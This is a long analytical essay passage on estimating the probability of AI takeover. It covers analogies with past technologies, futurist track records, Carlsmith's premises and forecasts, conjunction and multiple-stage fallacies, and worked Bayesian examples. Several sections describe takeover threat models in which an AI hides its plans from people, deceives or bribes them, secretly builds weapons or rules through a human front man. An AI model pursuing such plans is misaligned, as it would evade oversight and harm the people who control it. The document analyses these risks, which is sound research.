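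## Comparing takeover with other speculative technologies

Since nobody can safely test a whole takeover, people on both sides compare it with other ambitious engineering projects. Those who think takeover is feasible cite space rockets and nuclear energy, which people doubted until they worked. Sceptics cite fusion power, which engineers have pursued for over seventy years without building a power station. The relevance of these comparisons depends on why those projects succeeded or failed.

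### Rockets and satellites

In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that a rocket could go fast enough for space travel. According to Epoch AI, this was 41 years before any rocket climbed above 100 km, the usual boundary of space. He derived an equation for the speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel)

Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 km per second. Liquid hydrogen burned with liquid oxygen leaves a rocket at about 4.5 km per second, so the rocket has to start out

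e^(11.2 ÷ 4.5) ≈ 12

times as heavy as it will be when empty. That is difficult but possible. With gunpowder, whose exhaust moves at roughly 1 km per second, the figure is e^11.2, or about 73,000. These are modern round numbers and ignore air resistance, but Tsiolkovsky reached the same conclusion, that liquid fuel would work and gunpowder wouldn't.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed geostationary communications satellites about 19 years before the first one was launched. A satellite about 35,800 km above the equator takes one day to go round the Earth, so it stays over the same place. Its signals can reach about 81 degrees of longitude in each direction, or 162 in all, so three satellites can cover the whole equator with some overlap. Clarke got this arrangement right but some details wrong, such as expecting crews to live on board.

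Both men relied on well-established physics, and both were mainly arguing that something was possible, which is easier than predicting when it will happen. Tsiolkovsky also couldn't work out from his equation who would pay for rockets. The first rocket to reach space was the V-2, which the German army had paid for because it wanted a weapon.

### Two famous dismissals

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He knew that nuclei held a great deal of energy, but experimenters were releasing it by firing protons at them. Nuclei repel protons, so nearly all the protons missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released.

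Rutherford was right about protons, but a colleague in his laboratory had discovered the neutron the year before, and nuclei don't repel neutrons. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that a neutron splits or transforms releases more neutrons. He didn't know which element would do this. Chemists in Berlin found the answer, uranium, at the end of 1938, and a reactor was running in Chicago by December 1942, nine years after the speech.

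The other dismissal proved correct. While planning the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller worried that its heat might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread around the world. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory, went to Michigan to discuss it with a senior colleague. Hans Bethe, head of the laboratory's theoretical division, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and later said he hadn't believed the idea "from the first minute". By the 1945 test, it had become a subject for jokes. According to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the fire would consume only New Mexico or the whole world.

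Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the reasoning in a secret report in 1946. They compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Where they didn't know a value, they chose one that made the danger look worse. The losses were still always greater than the gains. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes their one "disquieting" result, that at very high temperatures the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their answer, that only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce such temperatures, and that in a fireball that size a further effect would carry energy away.

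Rutherford's argument covered only one way of releasing nuclear energy, and someone found another. Teller's team put a limit on the whole process by which the atmosphere might burn, so their argument didn't depend on how the fire started. They still left open a remote chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and asked for more research. A sceptic about AI takeover would want an argument like Teller's, but most of the available ones are closer to Rutherford's. They show that a particular weapon or hiding place would probably fail, and leave the others to be examined.

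Percy Bridgman, another Nobel-winning physicist, had a more general worry before an underwater bomb test in 1946. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but thought nobody had enough imagination to foresee what might happen in such unfamiliar conditions. People make the same argument about superintelligence. It is a reason to check carefully, but it applies equally to every unprecedented experiment, including those that turned out to be safe.

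### Fusion power and the Dyson sphere

By 1939, physicists understood how the Sun produces energy by fusing hydrogen, and in 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb. In 1960, Clarke suggested that huge factories might be using cheap fusion power to extract metals from seawater before the end of the century, but no power station runs on fusion even now. In December 2022, an American laboratory hit a fuel pellet with 2.05 megajoules of laser light and got 3.15 megajoules out. This was the first time a fusion experiment had released more energy than the lasers delivered, though the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

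Engineers knew the physics of fusion and had a working example in the Sun, but they still haven't made fusion power work. The Sun is a limited guide because its own gravity holds its fuel together, and its core produces only a few hundred watts per cubic metre, far too little for a power station. Engineers have to make fusion happen much faster in a much smaller space, and they have no natural example of that to copy.

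The nuclear bomb arrived quickly because it only has to work once and can destroy itself in the process, whereas a power station has to contain the reaction and keep it going for years. Similarly, an AI might do great damage once with a stolen weapon, but a takeover would require it to control a world that has to keep functioning.

The Dyson sphere is a different case because nobody has tried to build one. The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in 1960 and, according to Metavert's *Dyson Sphere*, considered a rigid shell around a star unstable and mechanically implausible. The version people take seriously, a vast swarm of separate solar collectors, breaks no known physical law. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses.

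Dyson thought an intelligent species would probably surround its star within a few thousand years of industrialising. The claim that Epoch AI criticises puts Dyson swarms only a few years after AI research is automated. The two predictions differ by a factor of about a thousand, and there is no record of attempts that could help anyone choose between them. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to dismantle Mercury falls between the two, at about three decades, but depends on machines that nobody has designed. A Dyson sphere is therefore a poor example for either side, and the lack of failures isn't evidence of how hard one would be to build.

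### What the successful projects had in common

Five features seem to explain much of what happened in these cases. The table leaves out igniting the atmosphere, because nobody was trying to do it.

| Project | Was the physics known? | Is there an example in nature? | Do the early steps pay for themselves? | Can the builders afford to fail? | Does anyone resist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space rockets | Yes | No | Partly, as weapons | Yes | Hardly anyone |
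| Communications satellites | Yes | Yes, the Moon stays in orbit | Yes, soon after the first ones | Yes | Hardly anyone |
| Nuclear energy, as of 1933 | Only partly | Yes, radioactive elements release it slowly | No, governments paid during a war | Mostly | Wartime enemies, from a distance |
| Fusion power | Yes | Yes, but people can't copy it | No | Yes, but each attempt takes years | Hardly anyone |
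| Dyson sphere | Yes | No | Probably, once the first collectors work | Probably | Nobody has tried |
| Karnofsky's takeover | Yes | Partly, since people have conquered other people | The early steps do | Until somebody notices | Yes |

None of these features guarantees success. Rockets succeeded with no example in nature, and nuclear energy succeeded although an essential part of the physics was missing in 1933. The physics of fusion power is known and no adversary opposes it, but its most obvious disadvantage is that it can't earn money early on, because a reactor that produces slightly less electricity than it uses has none to sell. Satellites, by contrast, could earn money as soon as one relayed telephone calls.

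Karnofsky's scenario does well on physics but has mixed support from natural examples. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that uses historical analogies to argue for the danger, says that a much smarter and better organised newcomer typically rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, in ways the previous occupants can't undo. Humans did roughly this to other animals. But stronger parties have also lost, as the United States did in Vietnam, and a list made up mostly of victories will make winning look easy. No group of people has ever gained permanent control of the whole world.

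Funding is the strongest argument for writers who worry about AI takeover. The most expensive part of the scenario is building AI that can do skilled work, and companies are already paying for that because they expect to profit. The AI's first steps in the scenario also bring in money. In this respect, takeover is more like satellites, which already earn revenue, than fusion power, which has yet to be sold commercially.

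The companies are paying for useful AI, though, and would presumably stop if they knew it was plotting against them. The military step would need money from elsewhere and a working supply chain. One participant in online discussions thinks a large share of the estimated danger depends on the assumption that a superintelligence could maintain long supply lines with almost no effort. If it can't, he argues, a takeover would take the AI much more effort, and restricting AIs or making deals with them would be more likely to work.

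### Opponents and second attempts

The last two columns of the table are where sceptics see the greatest difference. A rocket engineer whose rocket explodes can publish what went wrong and build another. An AI that fails may alert the people it is trying to defeat. Suppose each attempt at a difficult step works with probability *p*, and each failure leads people to shut the AI down with probability *d*. If the AI can try again whenever they don't, its chance of eventually succeeding is

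*p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*).

If each attempt has a 20% chance of working, the result depends heavily on how alert people are:

| Chance that a failure ends the plan | Chance of eventually succeeding |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

The rocket engineer is in the top row. Sceptics think an AI would be near the bottom, while worried writers think it would be nearer the top because people miss so much misbehaviour. Companies could measure *d* for small offences by counting how often they catch a misbehaving AI. The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same, but an AI could learn from a failure that nobody noticed, and people could improve their defences after catching one.

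Sceptics also point to the limited time an AI may have to take over. Tsiolkovsky's idea was still usable when an army wanted it 41 years later. An AI may have only a year or two before its makers replace it with a newer model, whose goals might be different. Karnofsky's later infiltration scenario avoids the need to hurry, but it works only if each generation of AI passes the plan on or arrives at it independently.

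An AI attempting a takeover could also face open opposition. One critic of these scenarios points out that governments can freeze an AI's bank accounts and blockade any territory it openly controls. The critic writes that an AI would need great effort to become as powerful as Vladimir Putin, and even he has had trouble imposing his will on his neighbours. An AI that ruled through a human front man would depend on that person to keep its followers loyal. A reader replied that people without official titles have often ruled through someone else, though sometimes the figurehead stopped listening. *Takeover Not Required* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, outlines the two main answers to opposition. The AI's plans might go unnoticed, or it might have enough skill and power to carry them out anyway.

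Large projects can be kept secret for a while. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making. But the US government protected the secret with police, censors and army bases, and Soviet spies still infiltrated the project. An AI hiding from governments would not have that protection.

Writers worried about takeover also say that the comparison with engineering is misleading, because an AI can change its plan and a bridge or a reactor can't. If officials block one factory, the AI can try another country, bribe somebody, or wait. An AI does differ from a bridge in this way, but it should be compared with the engineers, who are also intelligent and can change their plans. That ability helps only if some available plan works. Fusion researchers have tried magnets, lasers and many shapes of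 container, with nobody working against them, and they still don't have a power station.

An AI might have more options than fusion engineers do, because its obstacles include people, whom it can deceive or pay. But people can also change their plans. Some critics object that "it would find another way" can be said of any obstacle, so it can't be evidence about a particular one. A defender replied that a general argument can still be true, because anyone whose opponent is smarter and has more options is in trouble. Even so, anyone estimating the risk still has to ask how many other ways there are, as with nanotechnology.

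### "It sounds like science fiction"

Many people dismiss AI takeover as science fiction without comparing its features with those of other technologies. José Luis Ricón takes this complaint seriously in his essay on Nintil. He found that writers often explain an AI's victory with abilities such as nanotechnology and irresistible persuasion, which he leaves out of his own scenario. In one scenario he quotes, a superintelligence discovers a pattern of buzzes and hums that puts listeners into a trance and makes them obey. In another, an AI throws cupcakes at a puppy, which leads to a civil war in Brazil through a long chain of planned accidents.

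Ricón uses "sci-fi" to mean a future invention that may or may not work out, not an impossible one, and he notes that many ordinary things were once science fiction. Clarke wrote both science fiction and a correct account of communications satellites. Sounding like fiction is therefore very weak evidence that something can't happen. It isn't evidence that it will happen either, because people who cite the fiction that came true rarely mention the fiction that didn't.

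The complaint often identifies a weak step. If a story needs an invention that has a 10% chance of working, the whole story can't be more than 10% likely, however solid the other steps are. In 2013, a writer quoted by Ricón made a similar criticism of nanotechnology, calling it an unnecessary detail that would make readers dismiss the argument as absurd. Removing it leaves fewer assumptions to defend, though it doesn't raise the overall probability of a takeover. Ricón also quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who observed in 2019 that many AI researchers found at least the short versions of these arguments implausible. Garfinkel thought this deserved some weight, and that sketchy thought experiments were hard to connect with anything recognisable.

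Ricón's own test is whether a plan depends on predicting something that can't be predicted well. He thinks software can allow surprising exploits because it follows exact rules. In 2021, for example, researchers found that the Pegasus spyware had taken over phones when they opened a file, by using an old image format to build a working computer inside the phone. He doesn't expect equally strange tricks to work on whole societies. Ricón writes that Hitler was a skilled speaker but succeeded partly because Germans were already angry about the First World War, and that no speaker could have persuaded them that paperclips were the only thing worth making. He also thinks an AI sent back to seventeenth-century London might be able to do very little, because it would have no networks to break into and nobody would be used to taking instructions from a screen.

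By this test, the hacking in Karnofsky's scenario is believable and the cupcakes are not. Recruiting people falls in between, because con artists do it regularly but can't be sure who will go to the police.

The computer scientist Cal Newport says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. If he is right, scenarios that require either company to build one can't happen, but Karnofsky's scenario doesn't require superintelligence.

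### Why remembered predictions mislead

Tsiolkovsky and Clarke are famous partly because they were right. Epoch AI's Denain and Ho admit that they chose these examples to illustrate their point, and that the record might look much worse with all the failures included. A made-up example shows how much worse. Suppose 1,000 engineers each predict a new technology and 50 of them turn out to be right. If later writers remember 80% of the successes and 2% of the failures, they will know of 40 successes and 19 failures, a success rate of

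40 ÷ (40 + 19) ≈ 68%,

when the true rate was 5%.

Famous dismissals are also a biased sample of expert predictions. People quote Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power because he was wrong, but hardly anyone quotes the many physicists who correctly dismissed perpetual-motion machines. A collection of experts who said "never" will therefore make experts look less reliable than they are.

One remedy is to choose forecasters for something other than their accuracy and then count everything they predicted. Karnofsky did this in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* with Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, who were famous for their stories. He asked the research group Arb to collect predictions from their non-fiction, and it found 475 files, about a third of what they had written. The scores below cover predictions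 at least 30 years ahead and leave out those the scorers found ambiguous.

| Writer | All predictions correct | Predictions about technology alone | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on telephone screens and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke, who foresaw communications satellites, was wrong slightly more often than he was right. Together the three writers got 171 of 389 predictions right, or 44%. Counting another 69 ambiguous predictions as failures would lower this to 37%.

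Karnofsky calls the record mediocre but not hopeless. He thinks forecasts about AI deserve more trust than the forecasts in that record, because people have spent thousands of hours on them and trained themselves to judge their own uncertainty. He had a reason to want futurists to look reliable, since he was defending his own claim that AI could make this the most important century in history. However, he published the individual predictions so that others could check them.

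Dan Luu, a software engineer, was much harsher. He took a list of well-known futurists from Wikipedia and graded those who had made enough clear predictions. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu found that most of them made many predictions and then counted only the successes. Someone who makes 500 predictions with a 4% success rate can cite 20 correct ones.

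Kurzweil's measured accuracy also depends heavily on who scores his predictions. He claims to be 86% accurate, but Luu got 7% from the same list. Karnofsky cites two reviews of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. The first found about as many of his predictions for 2009 true as false, and the second found 52% of those for 2019 plainly false. *Assessing Kurzweil*, a report on the 2009 predictions, considers him an acceptable forecaster who is very bad at judging himself. It notes that his predictions were not yes-or-no questions, so even 30% accuracy would be much better than guessing.

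These studies correct the impression left by a few famous successes, but they can't be used to calculate the probability of takeover. A success rate depends on how bold the predictions are. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, has won all 23 of the bets he has reported, largely by betting against other people's rash claims. Most of the futurists' predictions were also about things that customers or governments wanted, such as videophones, which nobody was trying to stop.

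The reasons for failure carry over better. Luu found that poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas to everything, knew their subjects superficially and didn't study their mistakes. Kurzweil, for instance, wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon be rising by more than a year. Luu puts the actual increase at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. The better forecasters, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their industry in detail. Both worried writers and sceptics rely on one big idea when the former answer every practical obstacle by saying that the AI will be very intelligent and the latter answer every new result by saying that technology always takes longer than expected.

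### What to do with a comparison

The table of projects doesn't give a meaningful success rate, because no rule determined which projects went into it. Three of the five earlier projects succeeded, which gives 60%. Leaving out the Dyson sphere, because nobody has tried it, raises the rate to 75%. Adding flying cars, cities under the sea and holidays on the Moon to the original five lowers it to about 38%.

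A comparison is more useful for finding overlooked questions. Fusion power gives us a reason to look for any stage of a plan that costs a great deal and brings in nothing until it is finished. In Karnofsky's scenario, that stage is secretly producing enough weapons to defeat an army. We can't infer from the history of fusion how long this would take an AI or how likely it is to succeed. Estimating that would require evidence on how long real arms factories take to build, what purchases they require, and how often inspectors find the hidden ones.

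## Combining the steps into one judgement

An assessor must combine base rates, engineering estimates and tests of AI abilities into one probability. The usual way is to split the scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) while working at Open Philanthropy, and more than thirty people have since assigned their own probabilities to his steps.

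### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith considers AI systems that make plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He makes six claims about the period up to 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. Twenty-one superforecasters answered the same questions in 2023.

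| Claim | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
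| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's numbers give

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

The first five claims in Carlsmith's argument together amount to a takeover, and their probabilities multiply to about 5%. He gives the third claim only 40%, partly because training systems hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He gives the fifth 40% because the world might act after a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The physical obstacles to a takeover also belong under the fifth claim, so an engineering study would mainly change that claim's probability.

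In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the individual probabilities are enough to produce this increase, since adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five claims would raise the product from 5% to 12%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to 40%.

The reviewers Open Philanthropy recruited disagreed far more than that. One philosopher gave 0.00002%, mostly because he gave the third claim 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. Kokotajlo gave 65%, and Nate Soares of MIRI gave more than 77%. The superforecasters gave 1%. They were more confident than Carlsmith about the first three claims, whose probabilities multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him, but much less confident about the last three, whose probabilities multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him. So they expected people to build dangerous systems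 but thought the damage would probably stay limited.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment about an imaginary woman called Linda, a philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

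Tversky and Kahneman found that professional forecasters made the same mistake. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates for a narrower event, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break. Karnofsky's secret headquarters similarly makes a takeover easier to imagine, but a takeover involving one can't be more likely than a takeover of any kind.

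In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticises AI 2027, a story that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. In the darker of its two endings, the AI has replaced humanity by 2035 with engineered creatures who sit in offices and approve of everything it does. Marcus sympathises with the aim of making people take AI risk seriously, but he thinks the text persuades readers mostly through storytelling, because it never explains how anyone builds the later agents and gives no probabilities for the steps or for other outcomes.

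He then supplies some numbers himself. If the story needs eight independent things to happen and each has a 5% chance, the probability is

0.05⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about one in 26 billion. Marcus calls 5% generous, but the assumption of independence matters more. An AI that is very good at AI research makes it much more likely that a better one will follow. Suppose the first step has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability is then

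0.05 × 0.6⁷ ≈ 0.14%,

about 36 million times higher. Marcus also treats lateness as failure. He points out that if one step takes longer than planned, everything after it moves back, but a takeover in 2045 would still be a takeover. His doubts about the first step look weaker now as well, since OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the short research tasks in its records.

AI 2027 doesn't claim that events will follow its story. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that the story was one of many possible futures, the one that seemed most likely to him and his co-authors, and that the real future would probably differ in many ways. He still thought it was worth trying to describe one. The published scenario includes notes about how uncertain the later years are, but readers have to click to open them, and one of its authors has since said that perhaps the front page needed a stronger warning.

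According to MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, nobody involved seems to expect events to move as fast as they do in the story. The authors chose the most plausible next step each time, and a series of most plausible steps can be a poor guide to the whole. Imagine a project with five stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking four. The most plausible length for every stage is one month, which gives a total of five months. But all five stages go that well only 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the time, and the average length is

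5 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4) = 11 months.

A detailed scenario does give critics something specific to dispute. The AI Futures Project, which produced this one, reports that the host of one YouTube channel thought the scenario underestimated China, the public's reaction to AIs that hack on their own, and the gap between test scores and economic results. Objections like these can improve the next estimate, and they would be hard to make against the bare claim that AI might take over one day.

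### Why too many steps give too low an answer

If a plan has five steps and each has a 50% chance, the plan has a

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

chance of working. Yudkowsky thinks people often get low numbers this way by mistake, and he calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his three objections and answers them.

When people estimate the chance of each step in a plan, they fail to update as they move down the list. Someone estimating the fifth step has to assume that the AI has already completed four, which suggests that the AI is very capable or that people are careless. If the chances therefore rise from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the plan works about 15% of the time. Yudkowsky gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination in 2016. At 50% each, Trump's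 chance was about 2%, but he won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived four stages probably has a better than even chance at the fifth.

Yudkowsky also objects that there may be more than one way to succeed. Suppose three routes to a takeover each have a 3% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.97³ ≈ 8.7%.

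If the routes all depend on the same thing, such as whether AIs from different companies cooperate, they succeed or fail together and the chance is still 3%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, so an assessor has to ask what the routes have in common before adding their probabilities.

His last objection is that people avoid extreme probabilities. If ten steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 35%. A cautious person who puts each step at 70% gets less than 3%. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps.

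Kaufman was defending his estimate of the chance that anyone could revive him if he had his body frozen after death. He says that he estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had happened, that he saw only one serious route, and that he wanted the answer to be high. He admits that it is hard to update far enough on imaginary events. But he notes that companies use the same method to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, and that it works much better than guessing the total. Those companies can count how many people reach each stage, but nobody has such counts for a takeover.

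Answers to Carlsmith's questions show that multiplying estimates for each step can give a very different result from estimating the whole directly. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median estimate for the whole was 1%. Kokotajlo's six estimates multiply to 44%, but he put the whole at 65%. The product of a group's medians needn't equal its median for the whole, so the superforecasters may not have contradicted themselves. Still, anyone who makes both kinds of estimate should try to explain the difference before choosing one. Carlsmith tried rewriting his argument with fewer steps, though he warns that a short list can hide how many things have to happen.

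People who list routes can make the opposite mistake. If ten independent routes each have a 0.2% chance, the total is about 2%. Someone who rounds each one up to 2%, because 0.2% feels too dismissive, gets about 18%.

### What has to go right for people to keep control

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) objects to lists like Carlsmith's, which set out the steps to disaster. He argues, as the concerned forecasters did, that survival requires many things to go right. Researchers have to foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The first company to reach AGI has to tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure, and must not leak the technology. Its rivals and the world's governments have to leave it enough time. He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes at over 90%. One of Carlsmith's reviewers similarly objected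 that listing the steps to disaster leads people to underestimate the risk.

Soares had himself warned about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he accepts that it applies to his list too. The things on the list are correlated, because a world that is competent enough to do one of them is probably competent enough to do the others. Suppose people have to complete ten tasks. There is a 20% chance that humanity turns out to be competent, in which case each task has a 97% chance of success. Otherwise each has a 50% chance. The probability of completing all ten is

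0.2 × 0.97¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 15%.

Multiplying the average chance for each task, 59%, across ten tasks would give 0.5%. Doubling the number of tasks would lower the true figure only to 11%. As Soares says, adding problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks he is unlikely to be wrong, and cites the American government's response to COVID-19.

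titotal, the physicist who examined nanotechnology, pointed out that the list leaves out a premise. It takes for granted that an AI with the wrong goals would defeat us. In the example above, people fail at one or more of the tasks 85% of the time. If an AI then has a 40% chance of winning, the probability of a takeover is

0.85 × 0.4 = 34%.

A colleague of Soares replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass. Few people can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, and programs quickly overtook the best human Go players. This is good reason to expect AI to think better than people, but an AI would need more than better thinking to equip an army.

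In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) make the related argument that there is only one way to specify an AI's goals correctly and many ways to get them wrong. This is probably true, but the number of ways to fail doesn't determine how often people fail. A word has one correct spelling and unlimited wrong ones, yet most printed words are spelled correctly.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has listed gaps in the case for AI risk. Advanced AIs may not pursue goals as single-mindedly as the argument assumes, their values may end up close enough to ours, and greater intelligence may not let them defeat people who work together and use ordinary software. On values, she points out that programs trained to draw faces don't leave out the nose, so AI might learn what people care about without missing something vital. Soares answered that the most face-like image a program could make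 wouldn't look human. Others replied that face-drawing programs don't maximize face-likeness.

Grace concluded that enough of these uncertainties might turn out badly to make concern reasonable, but she couldn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely. A reader suggested going through her list and asking what could stop each gap from preventing disaster. He thought the answers might make disaster look overwhelmingly likely, and put the risk at 80%.

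An assessor can check how much the choice of list matters by listing the steps needed for each outcome and estimating the probability of both. Suppose takeover needs five things to happen, continued human control needs five others, and each of the ten is given a 50% chance. Multiplying the chances gives each outcome about 3%. One or the other must happen, so the two should add up to 100%. The total is about 94 points short, so either the steps are not all necessary, or they depend on one another, or 50% is too low.

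### Allowing for a mistake in the analysis

Even a careful calculation may rest on a mistake. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. The actual figure was about 15 million. The scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg dealt with this problem in *Probing the Improbable*, which discusses whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. They argue that a study which finds a tiny risk really gives the risk on the assumption that the study is sound. The full probability is

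P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

Suppose an engineering study puts the risk of takeover at 0.01%. There is a 10% chance that the study contains a serious mistake, and without it we would put the risk at 5%. Then

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.5%.

Nearly all of that comes from the second part. A better study that gave 0.0001% would hardly change the total, but checking the study enough to reduce the chance of a serious mistake to 1% would cut the total to about 0.06%. The formula changes Marcus's estimate of one in 26 billion even more. If there is a 1% chance that his calculation is badly wrong, and a 1% chance of the scenario in that case, the scenario's overall probability is at least 0.01%, more than two million times his figure.

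Accounting for the chance that an argument is wrong also lowers very high estimates. If an argument implies a 95% risk, but there is a 20% chance that it fails and the risk is then 5%, the overall risk is 77%. Soares allows for this when he lists the possibility that his whole model is wrong among the reasons for hope.

### Karnofsky's scenario assessed twice

Suppose AIs that can do any skilled remote job are already in wide use, as Karnofsky's scenario requires. A sceptic and a worried assessor each estimate the chance that these AIs will take lasting control within fifty years. Their inputs are illustrative.

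The sceptic and the worried assessor first estimate how likely a serious attempt would be to succeed, using base rates from different reference classes. The sceptic counts 24 rulers who tried to conquer the known world and finds that none succeeded. The Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior used earlier for inventions then gives a success probability of 0.5 / 25 = 2%. The worried assessor thinks AIs would act as insiders, and so uses the recent success rate of coups, 25%.

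They update these figures with Bayes' rule, which is simplest with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if an attempt would succeed ÷ chance of the evidence if it would fail).

Nobody has found a quick and secret way to equip an army, and AIs still need tens of millions of workers. The sceptic puts the probability of seeing such obstacles at 90% if a takeover attempt would fail and 30% if it would succeed, so this evidence reduces the odds of success to a third of their previous value. The worried assessor puts the probabilities at 90% and 60%, because a successful plan might not need a new army, so the odds fall to two-thirds of their previous value.

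The other piece of evidence is how well AI did in the hacking tests. The sceptic thinks such results had a 75% chance if an attempt would succeed and 50% if it would fail, since an AI can be good at hacking and still lose a war. The worried assessor says 90% and 30%. These answers multiply the odds by 1.5 and 3. The results are

sceptic: 2/98 × 1/3 × 1.5 = 1/98, or a 1% chance of success

worried assessor: 1/3 × 2/3 × 3 = 2/3, or a 40% chance of success.

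They then multiply by the chance that AIs make a serious joint attempt. The sceptic puts this at 1% and the worried assessor at 50%, which gives final answers of about 0.01% and 20%. They can swap one input at a time to see where the difference comes from.

| What they exchange | Sceptic's answer | Worried assessor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01% | 20% |
| Their readings of the evidence | 0.04% | 7% |
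| The base rate | 0.14% | 2% |
| The chance of an attempt | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The chance of an attempt matters most, and neither historical base rates nor engineering estimates measure it. The choice of reference class comes second. The engineering evidence matters least here because both assessors find it inconclusive. A study that nearly ruled out success could make it matter more. If the worried assessor thought the obstacles were 100 times as likely to appear when an attempt would fail as when it would succeed, their answer would drop from 20% to 0.5%.

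Both assessors' base rates already account for human resistance and the positions of trust that AIs may hold, so neither assessor counts these again. Related test results should not be counted repeatedly either. If the worried assessor treated three hacking tests of similar models as independent and tripled the odds for each, they would put the chance of a successful attempt at 86%, instead of the 40% they get by tripling the odds once.

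Finally, each assessor can allow for the chance that their own analysis is wrong. If both assume a 10% chance that they have made a serious mistake, and a 5% risk of takeover if they have, the sceptic's answer rises to 0.5% and the worried assessor's falls to 18.5%, so they differ by a factor of about 36 instead of 2,000. But the sceptic may not accept the 5% figure. If they would put the risk at 0.1% without their own analysis, their answer rises only to about 0.02%.
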